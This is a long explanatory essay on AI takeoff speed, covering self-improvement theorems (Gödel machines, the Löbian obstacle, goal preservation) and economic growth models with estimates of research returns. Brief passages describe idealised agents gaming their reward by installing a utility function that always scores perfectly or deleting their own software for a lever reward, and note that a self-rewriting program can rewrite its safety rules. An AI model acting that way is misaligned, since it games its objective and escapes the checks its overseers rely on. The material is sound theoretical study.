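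Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be uploads, software copies of human brains. Machine learning advanced much faster than uploading, and the blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* how Christiano replaced Hanson as the leading defender of gradual takeoff.

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to make than the thing itself. If many people want the thing and the worse version is nearly as useful, someone will make the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an extremely powerful one would still transform the economy, so the transformation should begin before the extremely powerful one exists. Similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it.

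This means recursive self-improvement starts gradually. If AI contributes as much to research as people do, total effort doubles, and work that would have taken people a year takes about six months. Before AI made research a hundred times faster, it would normally make it two, five and twenty times faster. Takeoff could still become very rapid, but there would be plenty of signs beforehand.

The argument for slow takeoff assumes that AI systems become more useful smoothly as their designs improve. This assumption fails if a design is nearly worthless until its last part is in place, like a pile of uranium just below critical mass. Christiano argues against treating chimpanzees as an example of this, because evolution did not select them for skill with technology, whereas AI developers constantly work to make their systems useful and would notice a design that almost worked.

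That answer depends on developers looking for new approaches. A neglected approach could improve a long way before anyone tried to sell it, and its inventors could then run it on all the hardware that the rest of the industry had built for other purposes. The argument also gives the order of events but not the time between them. If AI went from mediocre to excellent at research in two weeks, there would be very little warning, even though the mediocre version came first.

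Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of economic output, which makes his prediction testable, but his definition does not include architecture. The first half of the prediction, that AI would go through a mediocre stage of self-improvement, has come true. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that accepts that self-improvement is real but does not predict a fast takeoff, describes AI tools as "abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs". These tools are mostly language models working with human colleagues, as we would expect at a mediocre stage.

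The length of the stage is less clear. On Anthropic's code-speedup test, Claude went from below skilled-human level to far above it in under a year. This suggests that AI can go from mediocre to excellent quickly, at least on one narrow task.

### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revived the case for a sudden jump in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered learning algorithm similar to the one the human cortex uses. He points to the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. People invented mathematics and spacecraft with no examples to copy, using the same brain design that evolved among hunter-gatherers and runs on about 20 watts.

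Byrnes thinks it would take very little research to get from this algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence. He suggests between zero and thirty person-years. A team of sixty could do thirty person-years of work in six months, if the work divided up neatly.

The number is so small because the new architecture would not learn by imitating people. A language model learns from text in which people have already done the thinking, so even a crude one can produce something useful. A system that has to work things out for itself would look like a toy until its learning algorithm was nearly right. By then, it would need only a few more refinements and more computing power to surpass people. Takeoff could therefore be sharp because of the design alone, and recursive self-improvement could make it sharper.

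This argument directly challenges Christiano. Mediocre versions of the new algorithm would exist, but hardly anyone would have a use for them because capable language models would already be on the market. The condition that a slightly worse version is nearly as useful would therefore fail.

People who expect language models to continue the present trend have several replies, most of which Byrnes discusses. One is that language models will reach superintelligence before anyone finds the new algorithm. Another is that AI researchers built from language models will probably find the algorithm, if it exists. The discovery would then add to an acceleration already under way, in a world that already had powerful AI systems. The jump would be smaller relative to everything else, though fast AI researchers would cross a thirty-person-year gap in even less time.

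A third reply draws on Hanson's point in the 2008 debate that a baby starts with a good deal of genetically encoded content about what to pay attention to, and that adults then teach it for years. If the cortex works well only with these additions, copying its learning algorithm might leave many details still to get right, in which case thirty person-years would be far too few. Byrnes bases his estimate on a judgement about how simple the algorithm is, not on a growth model.

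The rapid progress of language models since 2025 supports the first two replies by making it more likely that these models will reach superintelligence first or do much of the research that leads to their replacement. It provides little evidence about whether a simpler and more powerful algorithm exists. Byrnes's case would be much stronger if a system that learned without imitating people went from toy problems to outperforming language models within months, on modest hardware. If brain-like systems spent years as moderately useful products, improving a little with each version, that would be strong evidence against his view.

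## What has been proved about programs that rewrite themselves?

Exact descriptions of an AI that rewrites itself exist, and computer scientists have proved theorems about them. Neither side in the 2008 debate had such a description. Growth equations reduce a machine's design to one or two numbers, while these theorems start from the design itself, so they might show how it affects the speed of improvement.

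### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites any part of its own software once it has proved the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, calls the machine the "theoretical ceiling" of self-improvement.

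The machine begins with two programs: a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be mediocre, and a proof searcher. It works like this:

1. The designers supply a utility function, which defines success. The usual choice is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T)]. Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each time step, t is the present step and T is the last one.
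2. The designers also supply axioms. These describe what each hardware instruction does and costs, how the environment may respond, the rules of probability, the utility function and the machine's own starting code. A program can contain a full description of itself without an infinite regress, just as some programs print their own source code.
3. The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite, called a switchprog, and a proof about it. The searcher can only copy axioms, apply rules of inference, and record facts that it reads from the machine's memory, so it cannot slip in an unjustified step.
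4. It looks for a proof of a "target theorem": that switching to the new program at a stated time t₁ has higher utility than not switching. Not switching means carrying on with the present software, which would keep searching for other rewrites.
5. When it has such a proof, the machine waits until t₁ and hands control to the switchprog, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

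For example, suppose a machine has 100 days left and earns a reward of 1 a day. One possible rewrite would earn 3 a day, or 300 in total, but delete the proof searcher. If the present searcher would find a rewrite worth 5 a day after ten days, not switching would earn 10 × 1 + 90 × 5 = 460. The target theorem is then false, and the machine keeps searching.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function that can be written down formally, provided the axioms are consistent (they lead to no contradiction). Once the machine has proved the target theorem for a switchprog, starting that switchprog has higher utility than letting the proof searcher look for a different one. This follows because the value of not switching already includes the value of whatever the searcher would find later, so a rewrite with higher utility than not switching also has higher utility than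 waiting.

If the machine's axioms are consistent but wrong about how the environment responds, it can prove that a harmful rewrite is worthwhile. A rewrite is also "optimal" only relative to the machine's original proof searcher, and a better searcher might have found a better rewrite sooner.

### How long would a Gödel machine take?

The optimality theorem applies only if a rewrite happens. A Gödel machine that searches all its life and proves nothing satisfies the theorem too.

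Schmidhuber does prove a bound on how long the search for a proof takes. The searcher tries "proof techniques", which are short programs that write proofs. It gives each technique w a probability P(w), which is smaller for longer programs, and divides its time among the techniques in proportion to these probabilities. If some technique w would take f steps to produce the proof, the search takes at most a constant multiple of f/P(w) steps. Since 1/P(w) is constant for a given technique, the search time is O(f), the best possible order of growth.

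The constant can be enormous. Suppose there are ten possible instructions, so a 30-instruction technique has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and the technique needs 1,000 steps. The bound is then on the order of 10³³ steps, which would take about 32 million years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. Schmidhuber writes that the constants hidden in related search methods are typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

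Schmidhuber answers that a Gödel machine, unlike the related methods, can rewrite its own searcher and so reduce the constant. This is an advantage, but the machine must find the first such rewrite with the original searcher. Nobody can compute in advance how long this will take, because the bound depends on a technique that nobody knows yet and that may not exist.

The wait for a rewrite can also be short. Schmidhuber imagines a machine whose initial problem solver needs a very long set-up phase, in a world where pressing a lever brings the maximum reward. With simple enough axioms, the machine can quickly prove that it should skip the set-up and press the lever. Intelligence brings no further reward in such a world, so a provably optimal rewrite may also delete most of the machine's software, including its proof searcher, which would end self-improvement.

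A program that must prove a rewrite useful before adopting it will never adopt some good rewrites. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and these may include statements about the value of a rewrite. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, then humans cannot do much either. This seems wrong as a description of engineering, because AI developers adopt changes that work in experiments, almost never because anyone has proved that they will work. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical descendants of the idea, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, have replaced proofs with tests.

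Proofs might return in a more limited role. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, the computer scientist Nada Amin proposes that every self-modification come with a proof that the system keeps some chosen property, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes this idea worth revisiting. Proving that a change preserves one property is much easier than proving that it beats every alternative, but a proof that the property is preserved doesn't show that the change is an improvement.

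### The Löbian obstacle

A program that requires proof before approving a successor has a particular problem with successors as capable as itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a pattern of tiles. They found that the simplest version fails because of what they called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

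Suppose a parent program acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. If the successor takes an action b, it has found a proof in T that b is safe.
2. So T proves that b is safe.
3. So b is safe.

The third step assumes that T is sound, meaning that whatever T proves is true. T cannot prove its own soundness. If it could, it could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Because 0 = 1 is false, that would amount to proving that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

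Löb's theorem extends this to every statement φ. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. To see why, suppose T proves that conditional, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can deduce that T does not prove φ, which is equivalent to its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves φ.

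Now let φ be "action b is safe". The parent can take the third step for b only if T proves directly that b is safe. To take that step for every action the successor might choose, the parent would need T to prove every action safe, including disastrous ones.

The parent could avoid the problem by checking each of the successor's actions in advance. But this defeats the purpose of building something smarter, because a parent that could predict every action would already be as capable as its successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions, which they call Vingean reflection. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

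The obstacle seems to affect Gödel machines too. Suppose a machine finds a rewrite that makes its proof searcher twice as fast without changing which proofs it finds. The machine can prove that the new searcher will reach each later rewrite sooner. To show that this is good, it must also show that the later rewrites will be good, and its only evidence is that it will have proved that they are. Schmidhuber treats the benefit of such a speed-up as easy to prove. That is plausible when the faster search has other benefits, such as leaving more time for the problem solver, but not when all the benefit comes from later rewrites.

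One of several partial remedies is for a parent to approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that T₀ is sound, T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄, but after five generations the last agent uses T₀ and has no weaker system in the series to give its successor. This is a poor basis for unlimited self-improvement, since every generation uses a weaker system than its parent.

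Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to let parent and successor use the same formal system. In one of them, the axioms contain an unspecified whole number κ, and each agent accepts its successor's proofs only with κ lowered by one. No proof depends on the value of κ, so the axioms need not get weaker. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. Unlimited trust in successors leads to what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. An agent that must press a button at some point can prove each day that its successor will press it, and so never press it.

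Another remedy is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not prove that such agents approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

A designer could also keep a fixed proof checker outside the code that the system may change. The system would then never have to approve a new checker, but it also couldn't improve the existing one.

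These results do not prevent an AI from building a successor. They affect only systems that require a general proof that the successor is reliable, and today's developers do not require one. The obstacle might slow a very cautious AI but not a careless one.

### When does an agent keep its goals?

An agent that can rewrite its code can also rewrite its goals. A Gödel machine may change its utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one. Other researchers have asked when an agent that doesn't rely on proofs would also keep its goals.

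In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that could modify their own code, modelled on Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI. In their "simpleton gambit", the environment offers an agent the maximum reward for ever if it makes itself stupid. An agent whose only goal is reward accepts, and as with Schmidhuber's lever, this is the right choice by the agent's own standard.

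In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues found more general conditions. They compared three ways for an agent to value a rewrite.

| Agent | How it values a rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it would have afterwards | It may install a function that always gives a perfect score |
| Ignorant | By its present function, but without predicting how the rewrite would change its behaviour | It may damage itself by accident |
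| Realistic | By its present function, with its changed behaviour taken into account | It keeps its goals |

For example, suppose an agent's utility is the number of puzzles it solves, and it solves ten a day. It could install a new utility function that gives a score of 1,000 a day for doing nothing. A hedonistic agent compares 1,000 with 10 and makes the change. A realistic agent predicts that it would then solve no puzzles, which scores 0 under its present function, so it doesn't make the change.

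A self-modifying agent preserves its goals if it foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its current goals. The proof assumes perfectly rational agents, though, and a real system that predicts badly could lose its goals by mistake. The result also covers only changes that the agent itself chooses. A company that retrains a model may change the model's goals, whether or not the model would have chosen that.

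Takeoff cannot happen in this model because a realistic agent already picks the best available action at every step, so no rewrite can make it choose better. Studying improvement requires a model in which the agent starts out worse than it could be.

### How many steps would it take?

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) models self-improvement using a finite set of programs, each of which can generate other programs in the set. A score ranks each program by how good it is at leading to better programs. The system starts with one program, which generates a candidate. If the candidate has a better score, it replaces the current program, and the process repeats. Wang assumes that what a program generates depends only on that program, not on earlier steps.

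Wang's score is the average number of steps needed to reach the best program. That number depends on which candidates the system accepts, which depends on the score. Wang avoids this circularity by starting with the best program and working backwards.

In Wang's example, program 1 is the best of four programs. Program 2 generates it three-quarters of the time, so reaching it from program 2 takes 4/3 steps on average. Program 3 generates each of the four programs a quarter of the time, so waiting for it to generate program 1 directly would take four steps on average. If the system also switches to program 2 when program 3 generates it, the average falls to 8/3, because program 2 is more likely than program 3 to generate program 1.

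Wang then simulated random sets of between two and about a million programs. The first program chose uniformly among all of them, while each of the others could generate between 10 and 100 programs. The average number of steps to reach the best program grew logarithmically with the size of the set, so each doubling added roughly the same number of steps. By comparison, guessing at random among a million programs would take about a million steps on average. The system found the best program in all 100 runs with the largest set.

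However, Wang computed the score in advance, and notes that this takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. The simulation therefore shows how fast self-improvement could be if the system could always identify the better improver without any computation, which real systems cannot do. The result is still useful because it accounts for the direct effect of each program's design on the speed of the process, which the growth equations leave out. But Wang drew the designs at random, so the logarithmic relationship may not hold for real programs.

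Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, is less optimistic about most forms of self-improvement. He distinguishes three kinds of software that change themselves. The first only changes its code, as a virus does to disguise itself. The second improves within a fixed method, and the third improves its ability to improve itself. He expects the second kind to run into diminishing returns. His example, like one of Yudkowsky's, is a self-optimising compiler, which might become 20 percent faster the first time, 3 percent faster the second, and soon stop improving.

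Yampolskiy includes freedom from diminishing returns in his definition of truly recursive systems, but he does not prove that any program has this property. He leaves open whether such systems would still reach an upper limit after a finite number of significant rewrites. He also says the fundamental open problem of the field is whether any system can intentionally invent one more capable, and therefore more complex, than itself.

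If a program rewrites itself with no input and no randomness, its complexity, meaning the length of its shortest description, can grow only logarithmically with the number of rewrites. Zhang and colleagues cite Matt Mahoney (2010) for this result. Anyone with the original program and the number of rewrites, n, could rerun the process and obtain the final version. The final version's shortest description is therefore longer than the original's by little more than the length of n, which is about 20 bits for a million rewrites.

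This limit on complexity does not limit practical ability, because a more capable program need not be more complex in this sense. A short program that tries every possible line of play would play perfect chess, given enough time. A better chess program mainly finds good moves sooner.

### What can rewriting add without new information?

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It considers an agent that can consult some resource A, such as a database. C(A) is the set of yes-or-no tasks that some program with access to A could solve correctly for every input, with no limit on time or memory.

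Suppose an agent rewrites its problem solver, its tests and even its method of improvement, while consulting only A. By Lu's theorem, if the process always ends with a correct answer, the task was already in C(A), because a fixed program with access to A could simulate the agent through all its rewrites and give the same answers. If the agent also consults an outside resource E, it can solve only tasks that some program with access to both A and E could solve. Self-modification never lets an agent exceed these limits, but access to a new source of answers sometimes does, even if the agent's code stays the same.

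The theorem has strong premises, since it covers only exact answers to every input and requires a complete list of the agent's sources of information. The theorem is also very coarse, because C(A) ignores time. A rewrite that cuts a calculation from a million years to a second leaves C(A) unchanged. A fixed set of training data does not enlarge C(A) either, since a programmer could have included it in the original program. By this measure, GPT-2 and the best models of 2026 are in the same class, because both run on ordinary computers. Lu states that the theory does not limit how fast systems can improve in practice.

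Lu proves a more concrete result about learning. In one version, an agent has to discover a hidden rule by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions. Each input has 12 features that are either on or off, and the rule's answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features in a secret subset are on. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible rules. Since q answers can distinguish at most 2^q rules, an agent that must always identify the rule with certainty needs at least 12 answers in the worst case, however it rewrites itself between questions. Lu gives a method that never needs more than 12.

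Self-modification can still help the agent ask the most useful questions first. Partway through an experiment, Lu changed which inputs were common, then measured the share of inputs whose answers the agent could already be sure of, averaged over the stages before the twelfth answer. An agent that revised how it chose questions averaged 50 percent, and one that did not averaged 9 percent. But a simple fixed rule, which picked the most useful question for the current sample of inputs, did better than both, averaging 53 percent while examining about a sixty-fifth as many samples as the self-revising agent.

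The 12-answer minimum is an exact example of Benthall's point about data, though only for one small problem. An agent that thinks a million times faster still needs 12 answers. But real research seldom requires certainty about every possible case, and an agent that accepts some errors could often stop earlier.

### Programs that contain their own description

Zhang and colleagues ask which programs can change every part of themselves. They start from John von Neumann's work of the late 1940s on machines that reproduce. Von Neumann's design has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates the tape, and a controller. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine can build a copy of itself and give it a copy of the tape.

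Zhang and colleagues give a program the same structure. It has a body that does the work and a stored description of that body, which the body can use to reconstruct the whole source code. The program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version, which runs next.

They claim that this architecture is equivalent to "complete directed self-modification", the ability to work out and make any edit to any part of one's own code. The first half of the claim is that a program with this architecture can reach every possible source code through a finite series of rewrites. To prove it, they let the program accept every change and count through all possible strings until it reaches the desired code. Reaching a particular program of 1,000 bits this way takes about 10³⁰¹ steps. The same method can also reach every bad program, so the proof doesn't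 show that the program would improve.

The second half is that complete directed self-modification requires the architecture. This assumes that nobody supplies the program with its own code from outside and that the program computes its own edits, which excludes random mutation. The argument is that a program able to make any edit can also make an empty one, which means reproducing its whole source. A finite program cannot contain a literal copy of itself as a smaller part, so it must contain a description and something that expands that description into the full source.

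This half is less convincing. The definition requires a program to keep its editing ability after any edit. Taken literally, no program meets this requirement, because one possible edit replaces the whole program with blanks. Zhang and colleagues presumably mean to exclude such edits, but the theorem would then need to specify which edits count. They also conclude that a program that can reproduce its source must have a separate stored description, without ruling out other ways of reproducing it.

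The first premise excludes most of the systems that matter for takeoff. An ordinary program can open its own source file, and an AI agent in a lab could have access to the file containing its weights. Both get their code from outside, so they need no internal description of it. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that sustained self-modification requires their architecture, and they find no evidence that current language models have it. Even if they are right, models without it could still contribute to recursive self-improvement by building successors.

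They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it meets a given standard of performance. This follows from Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. A developer can still test a particular program for a limited time, and Zhang and colleagues limit their own evaluator in the same way.

If a program can rewrite all of its code, it can rewrite any safety rule in that code, so an unbreakable rule has to be enforced from outside the program. This is compatible with Everitt's result that a realistic agent could delete its goals but would choose not to.

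### Do the theorems imply a takeoff speed?

Zhang and colleagues show that their program makes the same series of rewrites as a Gödel machine if it evaluates changes with a proof checker and generates them with Schmidhuber's proof searcher. The optimality theorem then applies to both. The rewrites match in content and order, but not necessarily in timing. Two machines could count as equivalent even if one made its tenth rewrite after a week and the other after a thousand years.

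The optimality theorem is also compatible with waits between rewrites that shrink or grow. Suppose a Gödel machine takes a year to find its first rewrite, and each rewrite doubles the speed of its proof searcher. If every proof takes the same number of steps, each wait is half the last, as in the four-year series of computer speeds. If each proof takes three times as many steps as the last, the waits are 1, 1.5, 2.25 years and so on, and ten rewrites take 113 years. Every rewrite can be optimal in both cases, and the theorem doesn't determine which case applies.

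Lu's and Wang's results come closest to implying a speed, because Wang counts candidate programs, including those the system rejects, and Lu counts answers from outside the system. To turn either count into a takeoff time, we would need to know how long each candidate or answer takes. Lu's 12 answers might take 12 seconds if they come from a simulator, or 12 years if each needs a year-long experiment.

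## When does AI that does AI research speed itself up in growth models?

Economists already had an equation that relates research effort to the speed of progress. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how research raises an economy's productivity, and later writers applied it to AI:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β).

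The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at any one time. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts A's growth rate by 29 percent unless more researchers join.

If the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate of A therefore keeps falling. With β = 0.5, A eventually grows only as the square of time. Steady exponential growth requires the research staff to grow exponentially too. A then grows r times as fast as the staff, where r = λ/β is the return to research. With r = 1.2, a staff growing 10 percent a year raises A by about 12 percent a year. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research drives growth inside the model, but steady exponential growth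 lasts only if the supply of researchers keeps growing for some reason outside it.

AI could provide the growing supply of researchers from inside the model. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. If each efficiency gain makes an AI researcher proportionally cheaper to run, then, in suitable units, L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

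This is the basic growth equation, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 1 percent more researchers, which raises the growth rate by λ percent, but ideas also become harder to find, which lowers it by β percent. Growth is singular if λ > β, that is, if r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic literature on this feedback to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out when automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or explode. Solomonoff's 1985 equation for the falling price of computing was an earlier special case, with λ = 1 and β = 0. Setting β to 0 assumes that new ideas never get harder to find, so his model was bound to produce singular growth. If β is positive, whether growth becomes singular depends on how large β is.

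### Why r above 1 need not mean a fast takeoff

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r = 1.2 and p = 1.1. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7 percent, and the next doubling takes about 7 percent less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the series is

1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + 0.81 + ... ≈ 15 years

A thousandfold gain (ten doublings) takes seven and a half years, compared with ten years under exponential growth. This is a slow takeoff even though the growth is singular.

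The next table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping the first doubling at one year. The first row uses estimates for a chess program from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). The second uses default values from *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy. The other rows use illustrative values.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold gain | A reaches infinity |
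|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 6% longer | 13 years | never |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 5% shorter | 7.9 years | after 18.5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | after 15 years |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 24% shorter | 3.9 years | after 4.1 years |

The second row has a higher r than the third but accelerates more slowly, because how much shorter each doubling gets depends on the difference λ − β. The ratio of λ to β determines only whether the doublings get shorter.

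All the times in the table also scale with the length of the first doubling. Suppose that when AI takes over the research, there is enough computing power to run AI researchers equivalent to 32 times the human staff. With λ = 0.6, research immediately goes eight times as fast, because 32^0.6 = 8. If efficiency had been doubling every year, the next doubling takes six and a half weeks. The thousandfold gain in the third row then takes eleven months instead of seven and a half years.

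Takeoff can be rapid even when r is below 1. With the chess program's values and a first doubling of one month, a thousandfold gain takes thirteen months, although each doubling is slower than the one before. So r > 1 is neither sufficient nor necessary for a rapid takeoff. For this reason, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also makes assumptions about the initial speed-up, the diminishing returns to parallel labour and how far software is from its physical limits.

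### Estimates of r from past research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In steady growth, this ratio equals λ/β.

Erdil and colleagues compared this shortcut with a fuller method on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually detailed records. They measured research effort by the number of tests on the project's shared testing platform, and converted Elo gains into savings in computation, with about 99 points equal to one doubling of efficiency. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the shortcut gives r = 2.4. They got r = 0.825 when they fitted Jones's equation, with random variation added, to 255 measurements of efficiency.

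The shortcut put r above 1, almost three times the better estimate, which is below 1. It was too high because it attributed all the growth in efficiency to the increase in testing, when efficiency would have kept rising for some time even if the number of tests had stayed constant. The better estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could still be above 1.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each field and a count of the people who had published papers on it. One rate of progress cannot determine λ and β, so they started with a very wide range of possible values for r, centred on 1, and used Bayes' rule to narrow it.

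| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold at once) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

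All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. That estimate also rests on the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a claim in a paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also estimated r for language models, vision and reinforcement learning. Their range spans 1, with much of the probability above it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used historical estimates of r in a 2025 Forethought report arguing that fully automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion through software alone. They too found r above 1 possible, on mixed evidence. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google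 DeepMind concludes from the work of Erdil and colleagues that such growth is plausible enough to prepare for. This seems fair, since the estimates are too uncertain to rule out such growth and its consequences would be large.

A more serious weakness of the estimates is that nobody knows exactly what to count as research effort. Suppose efficiency grows by 30 percent a year, the number of researchers by 20 percent, and experimental compute (the computing power used to test ideas) by 60 percent. Counting only researchers gives r = 1.5 by the simple method. If effort depends equally on researchers and compute, it grows by about 40 percent and r is 0.75. The counts of published authors in the table leave out compute, so they may overstate r for a process in which only labour grows.

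Progress may also increase the number of researchers, because people tend to move into fields that are progressing quickly. This makes it harder to tell how much of the progress comes from the extra people. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this, even for Stockfish.

λ and β are even harder to estimate separately. For computer vision, the 90 percent interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6, and for β from 0.2 to 4. In the American economy, research effort and productivity have risen so closely together that 66 years of data are only about as informative as three independent observations. Economists can still estimate the ratio of the exponents under some assumptions, but takeoff speed depends on their difference.

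### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Another weakness of the derivation with L = CA is that it treats labour as the only input to research. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and in a purely software-driven takeoff the supply of computing power stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace L in Jones's equation with a combination of labour and experimental compute. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so researchers with little compute can make up for it by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back research.

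For example, start with one unit of each input, weighted equally, and multiply labour by 100. With σ = 2, total research effort rises about thirtyfold. With σ = 0.5, it only doubles, and even unlimited labour could not raise it further. Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for explosive growth in each case:

| Labour and compute | Condition for explosive growth | With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 |
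|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ > 1) | λ > β | Met |
| In between (σ = 1) | (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of compute in research | Met only if γ is below one-sixth |
| Complements (σ < 1) | β < 0 | Not met |

The condition for complements is by far the hardest to meet. It requires ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises, and if they did, a fixed group of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

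One estimate of σ, which measures how well compute and employees can replace each other in research, uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The method assumes that companies try to get research done at the lowest cost, so they should shift towards compute when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The estimated σ is the percentage increase in compute per employee for each 1 percent rise in that relative price.

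The first version of the model uses the raw amount of research compute as an input and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, the two inputs are strong substitutes, so limited compute would not prevent an explosion.

In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. If its research compute is ten times what it used to train a frontier model, it can run ten full-scale experiments. If tests at a thousandth of the scale are just as informative, it can run 10,000. Better algorithms don't raise these numbers. They let each experiment use less compute, but they also let the company train a better frontier model with the same compute, and the experiments have to keep up with that model. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from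 zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, so more AI researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The results differ because the two versions use different prices. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive because models grew so quickly. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first version, they were buying more compute as it became cheaper, as we would expect if compute and labor are substitutes. In the second, they were spending more on experiments they could not do without, even as the price rose, as we would expect if the two are complements.

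One argument for the second version is that taking the size of frontier models into account completely changes the estimate of σ, which should not happen if raw compute is the right input. However, Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. When the calculation holds training compute fixed, research compute is fixed too, and the estimate can only reflect changes in the number of employees.

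Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90 percent of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias σ if it were equally wrong every year, but it could easily do so if the ratio changed as the companies grew.

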